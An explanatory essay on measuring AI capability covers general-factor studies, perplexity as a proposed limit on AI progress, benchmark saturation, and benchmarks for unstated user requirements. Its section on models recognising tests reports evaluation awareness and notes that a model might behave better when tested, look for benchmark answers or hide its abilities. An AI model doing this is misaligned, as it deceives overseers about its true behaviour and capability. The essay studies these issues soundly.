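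Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The scores were positively correlated, and a general factor explained much of the correlation. They left open whether this factor resembles intelligence or accumulated knowledge.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found instead that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) fitted the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one. The two results are compatible because separate abilities can still be correlated across models.

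A general factor is also weaker evidence of general ability than it seems. Among children aged 5 to 15, taller ones know more words, but only because both height and vocabulary increase with age. Similarly, newer models have generally had more training of every kind, so they beat older ones at almost everything, even if improving one skill doesn't improve another.

Comparing models of the same generation avoids much of this problem, and such models often have different strengths, as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did in Game Arena. A single score is therefore more useful for telling a 2026 model from a 2024 model than for choosing between two current ones. Neither factor study tested complete agents, whose scaffolds could add further differences.

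### Perplexity, a score without annotators

Every benchmark in a composite needs tasks and a way to score them. Perplexity needs neither because it measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, which already contains the correct next word.

The model reads a passage that wasn't in its training data and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities p₁ to p_N that it gave to the N tokens that actually followed:

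perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N]

If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the average of the negative logarithms is 0.92 and the perplexity is 2.52. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between about two and a half equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report the 0.92, called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss.

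On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for AI developers. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. On this view, better prediction is the main thing to track.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's own results, which come from a dataset of the company's internal source code, according to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026). *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for more recent models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexity was about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and 2.5 for GPT-4.

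Perplexity is appealing partly because it can keep falling, while benchmarks go out of date within months. Pachocki suggests that developers adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits of this kind on 30 November.

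### What perplexity leaves out

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most important for measuring ability is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for solving problems, writing code and using tools. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the ECI:

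| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet similarly scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough minimum for a model's capability, but doesn't show how capable the model could become.

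This argument depends on the capability score being accurate. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with a clear right answer, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. Some of o3's lead over GPT-4.5 may therefore be specific to the kind of work benchmarks cover.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the figure. In *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) explains that developers could change training to worsen a model's loss without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) gives an extreme example: a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing Z because the formula takes the logarithm of zero.

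The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make a model behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic use different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the result depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz still considers the measure useful, but notes that OpenAI's figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The figure alone therefore doesn't reflect most of the progress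 that made today's agents possible.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with lower perplexity can be the less accurate one, even on questions with right answers. For example, two models might answer ten questions with two options each. Model A picks the right option nine times and is always 90% sure of its choice. Model B is right eight times with 99% confidence, and on its two mistakes it gives the right option a 45% chance. Model A's perplexity is 1.38 and model B's is 1.18, so B looks better because it was less confident in its mistakes.

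### How much does perplexity predict?

Ivanov measured how closely perplexity and benchmark results are related in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Because anyone can download these models, Ivanov could run them all on the same recent text and adjust for their different tokenizers. A formula based on perplexity and release date explained 90% of the variation in their ECI scores.

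That fit is close, but release date explains part of it. Among models with the same perplexity, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Overall, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of that progress happened without any change in perplexity.

Ivanov therefore estimates that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading closed models. Even that could overstate the slowdown, because nobody was working under a cap during those 18 months, and a cap would have given developers more reason to find improvements elsewhere.

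OpenAI's figures come from source code, and one criticism is that recent models have seen more of it in training. The choice of text may not matter much, since Ivanov's results were similar on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts.

Perplexity is thus a good measure of what a model has learned from text, but it doesn't cover the ability an agent gains from reinforcement learning and its scaffold. Kaplan's alternative combines a capability score such as the ECI, measured after all training, with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. This would capture the gains that perplexity misses, but it again requires benchmarks and people to check them.

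### Tasks that are easy to check

Composite indices inherit a bias from how people choose benchmark tasks. GAIA left out vague questions because a program couldn't mark the answers, and Shi and colleagues dropped tasks whose results they couldn't reproduce. Both decisions were sensible, but if every benchmark leaves out the same kind of work, adding more benchmarks to the average won't cover it.

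Training makes this bias worse. Reinforcement learning needs an automatic reward, so the tasks that are easiest to use in a benchmark are also the easiest to train on. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

If they are right, a rising index increasingly overstates progress on open-ended work, such as deciding which routes an airline should add. The gap is hard to measure precisely because there is no agreed way to score open-ended work. Specialists can compare finished work, as they do in GDPval, but even GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and a defined deliverable.

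### Saturated tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can't distinguish between them. MMLU, the multiple-choice exam used for Auto-Arena's first pairings, is a typical example. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much more than 93%.

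Raw scores hide how little room was left. In its analysis of another benchmark, WeirdML V2, Epoch AI allows for guessing and for questions that nobody can fully solve:

adjusted score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (maximum − guessing rate)

MMLU has four options per question, so the guessing rate is 25%. If the maximum is 93%, GPT-3's adjusted score is 28% and GPT-4.1's is 96%.

Saturation also makes a composite less precise. In the earlier example, model P scored 95% on the easier benchmark. If it had scored 97%, perhaps because the developers had corrected a few answers, its estimated ability would have risen from 149.4 to 154.8 and it would have overtaken model Q. On the harder benchmark, raising Q's score from 60% to 62% would add less than one point to its estimated ability.

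Agent benchmarks also become too easy as agents improve. Yehudai and colleagues report that agents have saturated the easier part of GAIA, which is one reason Gaia2 was created. With item response theory, researchers can add harder benchmarks to the existing scale, but they have to keep creating them.

### Models that recognise a test

A score is a poor guide to everyday behaviour if a model acts differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases.

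A model may consider the possibility without being sure of it or acting on it. The result also comes from tests of conduct rather than ability. A model that recognises a test of conduct can do better on it simply by behaving well. Recognising a coding test doesn't help a model write better code, though it could prompt the model to look for the benchmark's answers or hide what it can do.

For an airline, the risk is greatest when it tests whether an agent follows the rules under pressure. If every invented passenger is called "Test User" and every card number is a row of zeros, the agent may recognize the test and follow the refund policy more carefully than it would with real customers. More realistic test data should reduce the problem, but the airline can't be certain it has removed every clue.

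### Requirements that users leave unstated

Some of what benchmarks miss can still be checked. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents meet requirements that a user would expect but doesn't mention. For example, a user who says "Delete old documents to free up space" presumably doesn't want to lose active projects or files that have no backup. A user who turns on "Do Not Disturb" for a medical appointment may still want emergency contacts to get through.

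The benchmark has 205 scenarios, based on actions available on an iPhone. They cover unstated goals, irreversible damage, privacy, and accessibility for users with needs such as poor eyesight. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone, using a text file that describes the apps, their contents and some hidden rules. The agent sees the request and the available actions but not the rules, so it has to explore before acting. GPT-5.2 then judges the run against a list of criteria, such as whether the agent checked the backup before deleting anything.

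One model drafted each scenario and another attempted it. The first model made the scenario harder after each successful attempt, until an attempt failed or the loop reached its limit. A human author then revised the draft, and two experts checked that the hidden requirement was discoverable and that ordinary users would share it.

The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2 Pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of the scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed, so this score doesn't mean that agents mishandle half of all ordinary requests. The scoring is also strict, because an agent must meet every criterion to pass a scenario. With four criteria per scenario, an agent that met each one 83% of the time, independently, would pass only about 47% of scenarios.

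The checker came from the same family as the top model, so self-preference is possible. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter report high agreement between the checker and people, and the criteria are concrete enough to leave little room for subjective judgment. An agent that protected the files another way could still fail a criterion that names a particular step.

The benchmark makes part of the open-ended problem measurable, since a hidden requirement can be checked once someone has written it down. But people had to decide what users would expect, and the agents worked with a simulated phone. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter argue that the requirements carry over to other kinds of work. Testing that claim would require comparing agents' scores with how they treat real users' files and messages.

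### Do broad scores predict useful work?

Despite these problems, broad scores can be useful even if they don't measure general ability, as long as they predict something outside the tests that produced them. There is some evidence that they do.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict agents' benchmark results from more general measures. These included a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena and the first principal component of its scores on several benchmarks, which is the weighted sum of those scores that captures the most variation between models. For their main forecasts, they estimated future Elo ratings from release dates, then agents' success rates from those ratings.

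The study gives separate forecasts for different levels of elicitation, the effort put into improving an agent's scaffold, tools and prompts (Apollo Research's summary, 2025). For SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026, the forecasts were 54% with little elicitation and 87% for the best agents. The best published score at the time of OpenAI's audit in February 2026 was 80.9%.

An error of about six points is respectable for a forecast made a year earlier, and faulty problems in the benchmark may have lowered the real score. But scores had been rising steadily, so extending the trend without any general measure might have been nearly as accurate. The 33-point gap between the two forecasts also shows how much depends on the scaffold.

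Progress also sped up in 2024 on two different measures. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew 90% faster over the latest two years of its data than over the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an agent completes half the time, accelerated by 40%. Both measures depend mainly on checkable tasks, so these results don't show that progress on open-ended work sped up too.

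Similar evidence exists for tests that need little human writing. IntellAgent generates customer-service scenarios automatically from a company's policies and the structure of its database. Yehudai and colleagues report a high correlation between results on these scenarios and results on τ-bench, whose developers wrote their tasks by hand.

A score can predict which agent is better without predicting how good either one is. In METR's study, maintainers accepted far fewer fixes than had passed the tests, but the agents with higher test scores may still have been the better programmers. The airline can therefore reasonably use a composite index to choose five agents to try, but not to estimate how many passengers each will rebook correctly. It can find that out by running the five on its own requests. If their ranking there is nothing like their ranking on the index, the airline should stop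 using the index to choose agents.
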